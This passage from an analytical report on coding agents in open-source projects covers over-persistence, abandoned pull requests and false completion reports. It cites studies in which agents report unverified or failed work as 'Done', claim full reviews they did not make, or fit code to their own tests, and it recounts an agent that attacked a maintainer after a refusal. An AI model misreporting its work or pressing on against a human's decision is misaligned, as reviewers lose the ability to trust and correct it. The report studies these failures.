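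This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but much weaker evidence of whose idea the attack was. An operator can send a one-line suggestion in the middle of a 59-hour run, and there are no public logs of their messages. The operator's published statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the surrounding denials suggest that the operator left out a "not". The 75 percent therefore seems a little high, but there is no way to settle on a better number without the logs.

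Unless a human was posing as the agent, the agent carried on after a person with authority had said no. The only reasonable question left for it to ask was whether its operator could meet the requirement for human involvement. Improving the code or arguing for its quality couldn't help, because quality wasn't the reason for the refusal. A contributor can believe that projects should judge code without regard to who wrote it and still accept a maintainer's decision.

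The operator had also taken away the agent's easiest way to stop by repeatedly handing problems back to it. Agents in ImpasseBench did much better when they could hand a problem to a human. Given the operator's behavior and the instruction not to stand down, the incident is weak evidence of what the underlying model would do by default. The operator said they had switched between several models, so it isn't clear which one wrote the attack.

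### Training for completion as an explanation

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks, the same cause that RepoComplianceBench suggests for agents keeping banned work. Suppose an agent in training earns 1 point if its patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for extra steps. Stopping early earns 0, even if the agent clearly asks for help. Trying again earns, on average, the probability that the attempt works, which is never below 0, so the agent never does better by giving up. With a penalty of 0.01 points per attempt, stopping would be better whenever the chance of success fell below 1 percent.

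*Done, But Still Working* offers some indirect support. The standard instructions for mini-SWE-agent tell the agent to test edge cases before it finishes. When Yang and colleagues replaced that step with an instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed, the cost fell by only 8.4 percent, so most of the extra testing apparently comes from the model and not from its instructions.

They also showed that training can change the habit. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on 215 examples of submitting after its tests had passed twice on the same patch, mixed with 896 examples of carrying on earlier in a run. Across six repetitions of the training, the fine-tuned agents cost 30.0 percent less to run on unseen tasks and solved 1.2 percentage points fewer of them on average. Training on the same runs without the stopping examples did not reduce the cost. When the stopping examples came from random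 points in the runs, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2 percent of its tasks. So the model had learned to connect stopping with evidence from its tests, which an agent needs to do to avoid both over-persistence and premature handoff.

The fine-tuning shows that a model can learn when to stop, but it doesn't show that the model carried on because earlier training rewarded completion.

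The main problem for the hypothesis is that models differ so much. All eight models in ImpasseBench can repair software, and their makers presumably trained them to complete coding tasks. Yet with no escalation tool, the share of blocked runs that used up every step ranged from 0 to 90 percent across models, so rewarding completion can't be enough by itself to make a model carry on. Skill doesn't explain the pattern either, since the two strongest models and the two weakest almost never ran out of steps, while those in the middle often did. This also counts against RepoComplianceBench's suggestion that stronger models have more trouble stopping.

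Models from the same company behaved alike. The two GPT-5.6 models made about 11 calls after t\*, the two Gemini models made between 56 and 60, and the two Qwen models made between 14 and 22. This is evidence that something in each company's training affects over-persistence, such as a penalty for long runs or practice with impossible tasks, but not that rewards for completion are responsible. Pressure to finish may even have affected the Qwen models differently, because a model that has learned to always finish could either keep trying for 80 steps or submit whatever it has and call the task complete.

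Chen and colleagues trained no models, so they couldn't test the claim directly. A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same repair tasks with different rewards. One copy would earn points only for passing tests. Another would also lose a little for each step. A third would also get some blocked tasks, where it would earn points for asking for help after t\* but not before. The researchers would then test every copy and the original model on faults that hadn't appeared in training.

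If the hypothesis is right, the copy rewarded only for passing tests should make more calls after t\* than the original, and the number should grow as training continues. If the number stays flat while the copy gets better at repairs, something else is probably the cause. The comparison should include only runs that reach t\*, because an untrained model may stop early when it fails to generate another fix to try. It also needs several copies of each kind, since the six fine-tuned agents in *Done, But Still Working* ranged from 3.1 points worse than the original to 1.2 points better. An AI company could run a cheaper version by testing the checkpoints it has already saved during training.

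The test would need to include refusals as well as broken environments, because agents may carry on in the two cases for different reasons. In RepoComplianceBench, GPT-5.5 never withdrew its work after being told about a ban, whereas its successors in the GPT-5.6 family never used up their steps in ImpasseBench. The newer models may simply be better, but an agent could also learn to give up on a read-only folder without learning to accept a refusal.

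## Abandoning a pull request

Most coding agents can't react to a closed pull request unless something starts them, so an agent may stop responding on a pull request simply because nothing has started it. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, was an exception because it could react without anyone starting it.

*Abandonment*, which some studies call *ghosting*, means leaving a pull request without a response after a reviewer has commented. A person who stops answering has usually lost interest, run out of time or forgotten. An agent can't do any of these between runs, so an unanswered comment is evidence against the agent only if the agent received it.

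### Four causes of the same silence

Suppose a reviewer asks for a clear error message when the configuration file is empty, and two weeks later the pull request is still open. This could have happened in at least four ways.

| What happened | Who could have prevented it | What the record might show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the comment and ended its run without a fix or a reply | The agent | A session that ended normally with no commit |
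| The session crashed, or the account reached a usage limit | The agent's provider, or an operator who restarted it | An error message, or a session that stops partway |
| The operator never passed the comment on | The operator | No session after the comment |
| The agent pushed a fix, but the reviewer had stopped looking | The reviewer | The agent's commit as the last event |

Only the first case is clearly the agent's failure. In the last case the agent did respond, but a count of inactive pull requests would still include it. Such a count can also include pull requests that no person ever reviewed, which were the largest group among the rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues read.

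Whether a comment reaches the agent depends on product settings that a reviewer may not know about. In mid-2025, Copilot considered each comment on its pull request and decided whether to start a new session, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*. It responded only to people with write access to the repository. On 5 August 2025, four days after collection for the AIDev dataset ended, GitHub began requiring comments to mention @copilot. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that this lets reviewers leave notes without Copilot treating them as commands. If Copilot ignored "this hides mistakes" in July, it may have decided that the remark needed no answer, whereas in September the same remark wouldn't have started a session because it doesn't mention @copilot.

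Cognition's *Devin GitHub integration* says that Devin responds automatically to comments on its pull requests, even if they don't mention it, unless someone has archived the session. An optional setting restricts this to comments from people with access to the session, which would exclude most outside reviewers. Devin also ignores comments from other bots by default to prevent endless loops of automated replies, as Cognition's *Bot comment settings* explains.

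Claude Code can now watch a pull request and respond to reviews and failed checks, but someone has to turn this on for each pull request. If a comment is ambiguous, Claude asks the operator before acting, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*. The question goes to the operator's session, so a reviewer without access to that session may see no response and assume that the agent has abandoned the pull request. Claude also can't react on its own when someone else's change creates a merge conflict, because GitHub doesn't send a notification when that happens.

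Some of these causes leave visible signs in the pull request. According to GitHub, when a comment reaches Copilot, it adds an eyes emoji to the comment, and a "Copilot started work" event then appears in the timeline. If the emoji is missing, the comment probably never started the agent. If both signs appear but no commit or reply follows, the session may have failed, and GitHub advises the reviewer to post the same comment again. A reviewer who doesn't know this could keep waiting for a session that has already failed.

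### The ghosting study

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) introduced the idea of "agentic ghosting" in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They studied 33,707 agent-authored pull requests from AIDev in January 2026. They counted a pull request as ghosted if the project rejected it and more than 14 days passed without a new commit after a person gave feedback.

Among 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, the ghosting rate was 3.8 percent, or about 90. The paper gives separate rates for four of the five agents and omits Cursor.

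| Agent | Pull requests | Merged within a minute | Ghosted, of those rejected after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 42.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude Code | 523 | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Copilot | 5,017 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

It isn't clear whether the 2,364 pull requests include merged ones. One passage describes them only as having human feedback, while another gives 3.8 percent as the rate among rejected pull requests. If merged ones are included, the true rate among rejected pull requests is higher than 3.8 percent, though none of the four agents exceeds 10 percent.

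According to the paper's abstract, agents "frequently fail" at iterative refinement, which leads to ghosting. A ghosting rate of 3.8 percent doesn't support "frequently". The "10% ghosting" that the paper later contrasts with agents' instant merges is the rate for Codex, the highest of the four agents. Agents may often fail at refinement in other ways, such as answering promptly with the wrong fix, but the ghosting rate measures only failures to respond.

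Dao and colleagues also report that projects accepted 68.7 percent of the pull requests that they didn't merge instantly, and treat this as a sign that agents struggle once review begins. The figure is roughly right for closed pull requests. The acceptance rates that Nakashima and colleagues published for the same dataset imply about 24,000 merges among 31,300 closed pull requests. Excluding the roughly 9,500 instant merges leaves about 14,500 merges among 21,700 closed pull requests, or 67 percent. Including open pull requests lowers the rate to about 60 percent.

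The drop from the overall rate is weak evidence about how agents handle review, however. Every instant merge is a success, so removing that group must lower the rate, even if agents handle feedback perfectly. About 98 percent of the instant merges also came from Codex, so the paper's contrast between easy automation and difficult refinement is partly a contrast between Codex and the other agents. Nobody can review much code in a minute. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7 percent of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes, whereas those with at least one review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

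The ghosting rate is probably too low because the definition covers only rejected pull requests. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that a pull request left open and unanswered for two months doesn't count. AIDev's subset contains about 2,300 open pull requests, and if 4 percent of them had gone unanswered in this way, the number of ghosted pull requests would double. Copilot's rate of 2.3 percent is especially doubtful because more than a fifth of its pull requests were still open.

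The definition counts only a new commit as a response, so it can also misclassify an agent that replied without changing the code. For example, an agent that answered "this file is generated, so the fix belongs elsewhere" could count as having ghosted the reviewer.

Codex's high abandonment rate may be due more to its operators than to the agent itself. Among 167 merged Codex pull requests, Peralta and colleagues found none in which the agent revised its work after reviewer feedback, though they did find such revisions for Copilot. This would be consistent with operators having to relay comments to Codex by hand in mid-2025. If they did, a pull request dropped because the operator lost interest would look the same as one the agent gave up on.

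### Predicting how much review a pull request will need

Dao and colleagues ran the ghosting study mainly to build a triage model, which they call a "circuit breaker". Before anyone reads a pull request, the model estimates whether it will need a lot of review. A project could then hold back the most demanding pull requests or ask their operators for more information.

The team counted the reviews and comments on each pull request, including those from bots, and labelled the top 20 percent as high-effort. The model is a set of decision trees that uses only what is known when the pull request opens, such as the number of changed lines and files, the file types, the length of the description and which agent wrote it. It also checks whether the description contains a plan by searching for phrases such as "plan:" or "steps:".

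Dao and colleagues measure the model's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | Full model | Size of the change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Later pull requests | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Repositories the model hadn't seen | 0.83 | 0.65 |

A maintainer who looks only at the 20 percent of pull requests that the model ranks highest would find 69 percent of the high-effort ones, compared with 20 percent if they picked the same number at random.

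Size predicts effort mainly because a larger change gives reviewers more to comment on. A change to eight files is also more likely to involve several people's areas of the code and to trigger several automated reviewers, whose comments count as effort here. Small changes often get no discussion. The instantly merged pull requests had a median of 68 changed lines, compared with 104 for the rest, and were less likely to touch critical configuration files.

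A model that uses only the number of lines changed scored 0.93 on later pull requests but 0.65 in unfamiliar repositories. It can't memorise repositories, so the drop probably reflects a different mix of pull requests in the two tests. The later pull requests may include many tiny changes that operators merged without discussion, which are easy to tell apart from large ones. A project that wants to adopt the full model should therefore expect a score closer to 0.83.

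A high AUC can be of little use when high-effort pull requests are rare. Among changes of up to 50 lines, the model's AUC was 0.96, but only 3.5 percent of the pull requests it ranked in the top fifth (about 12 of 340) were high-effort. Among changes of 124 to 324 lines, the share was 50.4 percent, compared with 32.9 percent when the team ranked them by size alone.

The bigger problem is that the high-effort label doesn't measure abandonment. It includes a pull request that is merged after 30 comments but excludes one that the agent drops after a single comment. When Dao and colleagues read some of the high-effort cases that the model had missed, they found small, safe-looking pull requests that had stalled after subjective feedback. They call this "silent abandonment" and conclude that catching it would require watching what the agent does after it submits.

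They also recommend quickly rejecting complex pull requests that have no plan, because agents that included a plan in the description were less likely to abandon the work. This finding is tentative because it rests on only about 90 ghosted pull requests, and it doesn't show that writing a plan helps. An agent could also pass the check by adding the word "Plan:" to its description. A size limit could block a large refactoring the project needs, so the team suggests exceptions for pull requests linked to an issue. That would be a better rule for most projects, since a linked issue is at least some evidence that somebody wanted the change.

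### Fixes that projects closed for inactivity

Abujadallah and colleagues come closer to explaining why pull requests go silent, because they read the threads of 306 rejected bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Projects or bots had closed 53 of them (17.3 percent) for inactivity, the most common reason the team could identify. Those 53 were about a third of the 155 fixes with a known reason for rejection.

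The category covers pull requests that closed automatically after a set period without interaction. The agent, the operator or the reviewer could have been the one who stopped responding, so the 17.3 percent is an upper limit on the share of these rejected pull requests that agents abandoned, unless they also abandoned some of the 151 with no clear reason.

Devin probably accounts for many of the 53, because it closed its own inactive pull requests. In the sample that Nakashima's team read, inactivity was the reason for 35 of Devin's 109 rejections (32.1 percent) but only six of the other four agents' 436 (1.4 percent).

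Devin looks worst by this measure but best in the ghosting study, at 0.9 percent. This may be because many of its inactive pull requests had never received human feedback. They would then count as inactive but not as ghosted, and the reviewers would be the ones who went silent. Another possible explanation is that Devin closed quiet pull requests after a week, before they could reach the 14-day limit. This is perhaps less likely, because Dao and colleagues report that changing the limit to anything between 7 and 30 days made little difference.

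Another 23 of the 306 fixes were unsuccessful because the agent or its provider failed. In one thread, a developer wrote that "Devin is currently unreachable—the session may have died" and decided to close the pull request. The 23 also include pull requests to which the agent never committed any code. Some of those could be the model's fault, since an empty pull request doesn't show whether the service crashed or the agent made no progress.

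Usage limits ended three more pull requests. Copilot told one developer that they had "hit a rate limit" on requests to its models. Abujadallah's team points out that each request to the agent can count towards the limit, so a reviewer who posts ten small comments one at a time may use up the operator's allowance. GitHub was already advising reviewers in 2025 to submit comments in batches. Three cases are too few to say how common this is, but they show that an agent can stop responding halfway through a review for reasons unrelated to the code or the feedback.

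A person can also abandon a pull request, even when the service works. Watanabe and colleagues attributed two of 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests to contributors who stopped responding. In one, a reviewer wrote "Waiting on this to be resolved" and linked to specific feedback. The contributor never addressed the feedback, and a bot eventually closed the pull request. Claude Code may never have received the comment.

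### Agents that wait for an answer

An agent can also abandon work by asking a question and stopping, which ends the task if nobody answers. The clearest measurements of this come from *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents build whole Python libraries from scratch.

Each of its 104 tasks gives the agent an empty workspace and one long document describing an existing library. The agent gets a single instruction at the start and no further human input. When it has finished, the benchmark runs the original library's tests on its code. The benchmark distinguishes two ways of leaving the work incomplete:

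- *Early termination*: the agent declares the task finished in fewer than 100 turns.
- *Non-finish*: the agent never declares it finished, because it stops to wait for a user or the system times out.

An agent that terminates early is usually overconfident. It leaves the task incomplete and falsely reports that it has finished. An agent that stops to wait makes no such claim and may correctly treat the task as unfinished.

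| Model | Early termination | Non-finish | Average tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 37.0% |

GPT-5 typically set up part of the library and then asked whether to proceed. It averaged 78 turns per task, compared with 181 for Claude Sonnet 4, so most of its unfinished runs probably ended because it was waiting for an answer, not because it ran out of time. The benchmark's creators suggest that GPT-5 was better suited to working with a person than alone.

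That seems fair, and it means the 84.5 percent is partly a product of the test. On a pull request, though, asking "Should I proceed?" can end the work if the question appears in a log the operator never opens. An agent should still ask when it needs a decision about the project, but asking permission to continue a job it has already been assigned is closer to premature handoff, which some agents also showed in controlled tests with brief faults.

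The 100-turn cut-off for early termination is arbitrary, since a capable agent might finish a small library in 80 turns. But no model passed all the tests for more than five of the 104 libraries, which means few of the short runs could have produced a finished library.

All of these models date from 2025, and their makers have replaced them several times since, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The underlying problem depends less on the model, because any agent that asks a question needs someone to notice it. Anthropic's cloud sessions handle this fairly well. An operator can answer an idle session later, and if its machine has expired, reopening the session restores the conversation on a new one. The reviewer still has to wait until the operator comes back.

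### Do agents abandon more often than people?

People abandon pull requests too. *On Wasted Contributions* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2021) examined 265,325 pull requests that outside contributors had submitted to ten large projects by May 2020. The researchers excluded merged pull requests and any that the contributor had updated in the previous six months, then searched the comments on the rest for terms such as "stale", "inactive" and "no response". This left 4,450 abandoned pull requests, or 1.7 percent. They checked 100 of these and found seven false positives. The search would also have missed pull requests where nobody commented on the inactivity, so the true rate could be higher.

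The team read 354 abandoned pull requests to find out why contributors had left. The most common reasons were difficulty with the maintainers' comments, a lack of review, failing CI checks and merge problems. New contributors and those whose pull requests received more than three responses were more likely to give up. Agents face most of the same obstacles, and although an agent doesn't get discouraged, its operator might.

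Reviewers cause much of the silence as well. In *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026) studied 14,234 pull requests that a bot had marked as stale in 19 popular projects, and sorted 1,500 discussion threads by the reason for the delay. The author had stopped responding in 15.4 percent and the reviewer in 14.9 percent, while 17.8 percent had no real interaction. In another 11.9 percent, the reviewer had replied at first but never gave feedback that the author could act on, which means reviewers held up considerably more of the pull requests than authors did.

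The table shows the human and agent figures side by side. The 0.3 percent figure is the roughly 90 ghosted pull requests divided by all 33,707 in the ghosting study.

| Study | Contributors | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatoonabadi and colleagues | Outside contributors | Abandoned, of all pull requests | 1.7% |
| Dao and colleagues | Agents | Ghosted, of all pull requests | 0.3% |
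| Nakashima and colleagues | People | Inactive, of rejected pull requests | 2.8% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | Agents | Inactive, of rejected pull requests | 7.5% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | Agents other than Devin | Inactive, of rejected pull requests | 1.4% |

The first two rates aren't comparable, so the much lower rate for agents doesn't show that they abandon fewer pull requests. The human study covers outside contributors to busy projects and includes pull requests that were still open. The agent study excludes open pull requests and includes thousands that operators merged themselves within a minute, so there was no reviewer the agent could have abandoned.

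Nakashima's team provides the best available comparison because it applied the same method to people and agents. Agents have a higher abandonment rate than people when Devin is included and a slightly lower one when it is excluded. The second difference could easily be chance, because it rests on three human cases and six agent cases. The category also includes pull requests where no one from the project responded. The data are therefore too weak to show whether agents in mid-2025 abandoned pull requests more often than people did.

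A better study would start from human comments that should have triggered the agent, such as an @copilot mention by someone with write access. It would count a commit or a written reply as a response, include pull requests that are still open, and compare the results with how often people answer reviewers in the same repositories. Copilot's emoji and its "started work" event would help distinguish a failed session from a comment that never reached the agent. For agents whose operators relay comments by hand, researchers would also have to ask the operators, since the public thread doesn't show whether a comment was relayed.

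## Reporting work as done when it is not

An agent's false "Done" is worse than no reply to a review comment, because the reviewer can see when a reply is missing. A reviewer who believes the false report may merge the pull request or spend hours finding out why it doesn't work.

Unlike a developer in a live session, a pull request reviewer hasn't watched the agent work. The reviewer has only the code, the description, the agent's replies and whatever the agent wrote about its tests. The code shows what changed, but not whether the agent tested it, for example by running the program with an empty configuration file. The agent's next session may also rely on what the agent wrote, so one false statement can mislead both the reviewer and the agent.

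### Mistaken, unchecked and contradicted claims

Suppose the agent writes that the program now stops with a clear error when the configuration file is empty. If it ran a sensible test that passed, but the program still accepts a file containing only spaces, the agent made an *honest mistake*. If the agent changed the code but never ran it, the agent made an *unchecked claim*, which may still be true. If its test failed and it reported success anyway, the agent made a *contradicted claim*, because its own record shows that the statement is false.

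*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django patch that shows how easily an honest mistake happens. The issue required a filter to accept only true or false. The agent added a check for those two values, along with a test, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the check still accepts 1.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, documents false reports by the coding agents. In four of these reports, the agent wrote that its code worked or that it had verified the code, although the code had never run in its final form. In another, Qwen3.6 received feedback that none of its web-research agent's citations matched, and one round later it called the agent complete and said that all the citations resolved.

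Agents also claim that a failing test is unrelated to their change. *FeatureArc* (2026), another coding benchmark, sorts these claims into those that a baseline test supports, those that nobody checked, and those that the agent's own record contradicts. A reviewer can ask the agent to run the failing test on the old code, which often takes a single command.

An agent's claim that work is done can be false whether or not the agent meant to mislead anyone. The session record shows what the agent did and wrote, which is enough to check the claim but not to establish a motive.

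### How often reports are wrong

False status reports made up 22.6 percent of the problems that developers complained about in Tang and colleagues' sessions, but that figure excludes false reports the developers didn't notice. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked each claim in 435 work reports from randomly chosen real sessions against the record of the work before it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2 percent), and three or more in 57. The paper's accuracy figures for its automatic detector imply that about a fifth of some 2,400 individual claims were false or unsupported.

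Agents made many of these claims after doing real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request came from a branch in the contributor's fork, so the changes never reached the pull request. Another agent reported that a fix was already on a pull request, but the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the fix existed. A third reported "All clean" after filtering a formatting tool's output down to a summary line. That line can also appear when there are errors, and a later check found one.

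The team also studied 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong. Of these, 69 percent overstated how far the task had succeeded. The share among all wrong claims is probably lower, because users notice a feature that still doesn't work sooner than a wrong explanation of why it broke.

Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three more user turns and under six minutes of recorded agent time. That is irritating in a live session, but the same exchange in a pull request could delay a merge by several days.

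Agents also overstate how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models by having them review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and say how they had scoped the review. The study counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5 percent, and admitted it in 19.6 percent.

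Failing to mention unfinished work can mislead a reader as much as a false statement. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 10 percent of its incomplete reviews, but in 66 percent it didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

The false claims also hid defects. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed 77 percent, but their readers knew that the files needed another review.

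These rates are for demanding reviews, not everyday coding. The benchmark has only five scenarios, which the team made harder because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

Training may contribute to these false reports. If a grader sees only the final message, an agent that claims to have finished may score better than one that admits a gap. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed similar rewards for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for honestly admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews, but we can't tell whether the training helped without comparing them to a version that didn't receive it.

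### What a completion report is worth

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) provides the figures needed to estimate how much a reviewer should trust an agent's report that its work is complete. Its benchmark, released in November 2026, has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase. Each step is a substantial request, such as moving a Lua interpreter from version 5.3 to 5.4, and starts from the code the agent left after the previous step. The agent has two to four hours for each step, and a separate program then grades the result, mostly with tests the agent hasn't seen. Nine models tried every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed every step of a task in 18.5 percent of its attempts.

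The team sampled 2,157 of the agents' final reports and had Claude Opus 5.5 classify them without seeing the grades. The agent reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming in 52 percent of failed steps and 73 percent of passed steps. In another 26 percent of failed steps, the agent disclosed a failing check or missing feature but may have given up too soon, as the median time left was 66 minutes.

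Agents rarely ran out of time. Only 12 percent of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the nine models, the median failed step left 77 to 93 minutes unused. But passing and failing sessions on the same step took about the same time, so telling an agent to keep working might not help unless the agent also checks something new.

Some agents saw the defect and explained it away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation specified 0, accepted the result because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of a mail command's arguments to match a test it had written itself, although the standard in its own workspace specified the original order. In these cases the agent had the evidence but misjudged what it meant, so they fall between an honest mistake and a contradicted claim.

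A clean completion report is 1.4 times as likely after a passed step as after a failed one (0.73 / 0.52). If a share *p* of an agent's work is correct before anyone reads the report, then:

chance that work reported complete is correct = 0.73*p* / (0.73*p* + 0.52(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to four values of *p*, the first of which is the benchmark's pass rate. The last column covers every other outcome, including no final report.

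| Share of work that is correct | After a clean completion report | After anything else |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 43% | 23% |
| 50% | 58% | 36% |
| 80% | 85% | 69% |
| 90% | 93% | 84% |

If 80 percent of an agent's changes are correct, a clean report, meaning one that mentions no problems, raises the chance that a given change is correct to only 85 percent. The reviewer should therefore read the code about as carefully as they would without the report. A reported problem deserves more attention than a clean report, because it lowers that chance by more than a clean report raises it.

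Some models' reports are more informative. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported completion without naming a problem, the step had failed 26 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent of all its steps. At that rate, such a report would raise the estimated chance that a step succeeded from 50 percent to about 68 percent. This model named gaps in 68 percent of its failed steps, while models from other companies did so in at most 37 percent, so a report from it that named no problem was stronger evidence of success. The exact figures may not hold for pull requests, since most are much smaller than these steps and reviewers don't reject every change that would fail one hidden check.

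### Building on a mistake nobody noticed

A false report does more damage when the agent's next task depends on the work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using 280 chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a fresh conversation and didn't learn whether its earlier work had passed the hidden tests. The ten models tested finished an average of 51 percent of chains with every test passing. Claude Fable 5 finished 51.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 53.2 percent.

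Agents completed about 95 percent of requests when they started from the developers' own code. Much of the drop to 51 percent comes from the chance of failure compounding over a chain of requests. An agent with a constant 95 percent chance of success would complete 20 requests in a row only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), and the agents did so 39 percent of the time. In some of the other chains, the agents repaired their mistakes and passed every test by the end.

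The study's comparison of different starting points is better evidence that mistakes spread. The table shows how often the next request succeeded.

| Code the request started from | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' code, verified | 95.1% | 93.2% |
| Agent's code, verified | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Agent's code, one earlier request still failing | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Agent's code, two still failing | 84.4% | 78.3% |
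| Agent's code, three or more still failing | 81.0% | 69.1% |

Both models built on their own verified code about as well as on the developers' code, but they did worse as undetected failures accumulated. Harder parts of a project could also cause this decline, so Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests starting from the developers' code. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than when they started from their own unverified work.

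Asking another model to review the work didn't solve the problem. Each of the ten models judged 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, and could write and run its own tests. They were right 53 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The lenient reviewers, including Claude Fable 5, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations, while the strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. These were difficult cases, because an agent had submitted every wrong implementation as finished, after fixing any errors it had caught. But the errors that remained are the ones a reviewer of agents' pull requests most needs to catch.

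### Pull-request descriptions

Agents describe their changes in different styles. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the pull-request descriptions in AIDev's popular subset. Codex used the most headings and lists. Claude Code and Copilot both wrote at length, but Claude Code used emojis and Copilot included more code. Cursor wrote polite plain text.

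Reviewers wrote their longest and most positive comments on Claude Code's pull requests. Cursor received the largest share of negative comments, despite having the second-highest merge rate. In the study, pull requests with structured descriptions got faster decisions, but this is weak evidence that headings help reviewers, because projects merged many of Codex's pull requests almost instantly.

A tidy description can also be false. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 closed pull requests from the same dataset. They scored each description from 0 to 1:

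score = 0.3 × (length suits the size of the change) + 0.4 × (the file types it mentions did change) + 0.3 × (wording fits the type of task)

A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7 percent) had one. The team then read 432 descriptions with partial or serious mismatches. Of these, 45.4 percent claimed changes that weren't in the code, another 22.0 percent left out significant changes, and 18.8 percent were placeholders or incomplete.

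Projects accepted 28.3 percent of the 406 pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0 percent of the rest. However, Copilot wrote 234 of the 406, and projects accepted only 3.4 percent of those. Many of these were probably drafts that described work Copilot never finished. Excluding Copilot's pull requests, the gap in acceptance shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20.

The 1.7 percent is also much lower than the 37 percent of work reports in which Yang's team found a problem. Gong's score only roughly compares a description with the changed files, and it missed 45 percent of the serious mismatches in a hand-checked sample. It can't check a claim such as "all tests pass", because the changed files don't show whether anyone ran the tests.

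People make poorly supported claims too. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,130 agent pull requests meant to speed up software with 1,130 human ones, up to June 2026, in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* Agents offered some evidence in 82.3 percent of their pull requests and people in 80.6 percent, but in both groups only about half of the pull requests with evidence included a measurement. Agents relied more than people on arguments about why the code should be faster and less on benchmarks, although their use of benchmarks had caught up by the end of the period.

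### Making reports easier to check

Attaching the agent's command log may not help reviewers much if the log is long. Guo and colleagues gave six models different kinds of evidence about patches, and the full session record never produced the best balance between catching defects and accepting good work. With it, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17 percent of the patches that left out required behaviour. People might do better, but few reviewers have time to read a whole session.

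A short extract beside each claim should be more useful, though nobody has tested this directly. It would contain the command, its unfiltered result and the commit it ran on. The unfiltered result would have shown whether the "All clean" tool had found errors. The commit would have exposed another false report in Yang's data, where an agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" based on a health check for an older version.

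Agents should also list what they haven't verified. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions for a separate checking agent, which must write "unverified" and give the reason whenever it can't run the decisive test. Smyth's agents gave misleading reports even though the prompt asked how they had scoped their reviews, so asking for candour isn't enough. Forms that agents fill in also need checking, because agents have ticked boxes that falsely deny AI use and left their own progress out of requests for help.

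A specific field for marking work as verified or not may still be better than free text. The agent had to fill in such a field in the experiment where Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness. It wrongly marked its work as verified in 22 of 510 blocked runs without the monitor and in 32 with it, a difference that could be chance. These false marks were fairly rare, but the experiment had no version without the field for comparison.

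Before a reviewer reads an agent's report, software can compare it with the session record. Yang's team built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting errors. It found 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60 percent when the team simply asked it to look for such claims. In one report, the detector flagged that an agent had promised "infinite scroll" but built a "Load more" button. The operator or the harness would usually have to run this check, because outside reviewers rarely have the session record.

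A model that judges success without checking specific claims is easier to mislead. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that confident closing language made model judges more likely to believe that a customer-service agent had finished its task, whether or not it had. In *VeeReview*, a model that judged how well pull requests were tested rated agents' work above people's, but the paper concludes that such ratings partly reflect how a pull request is presented.

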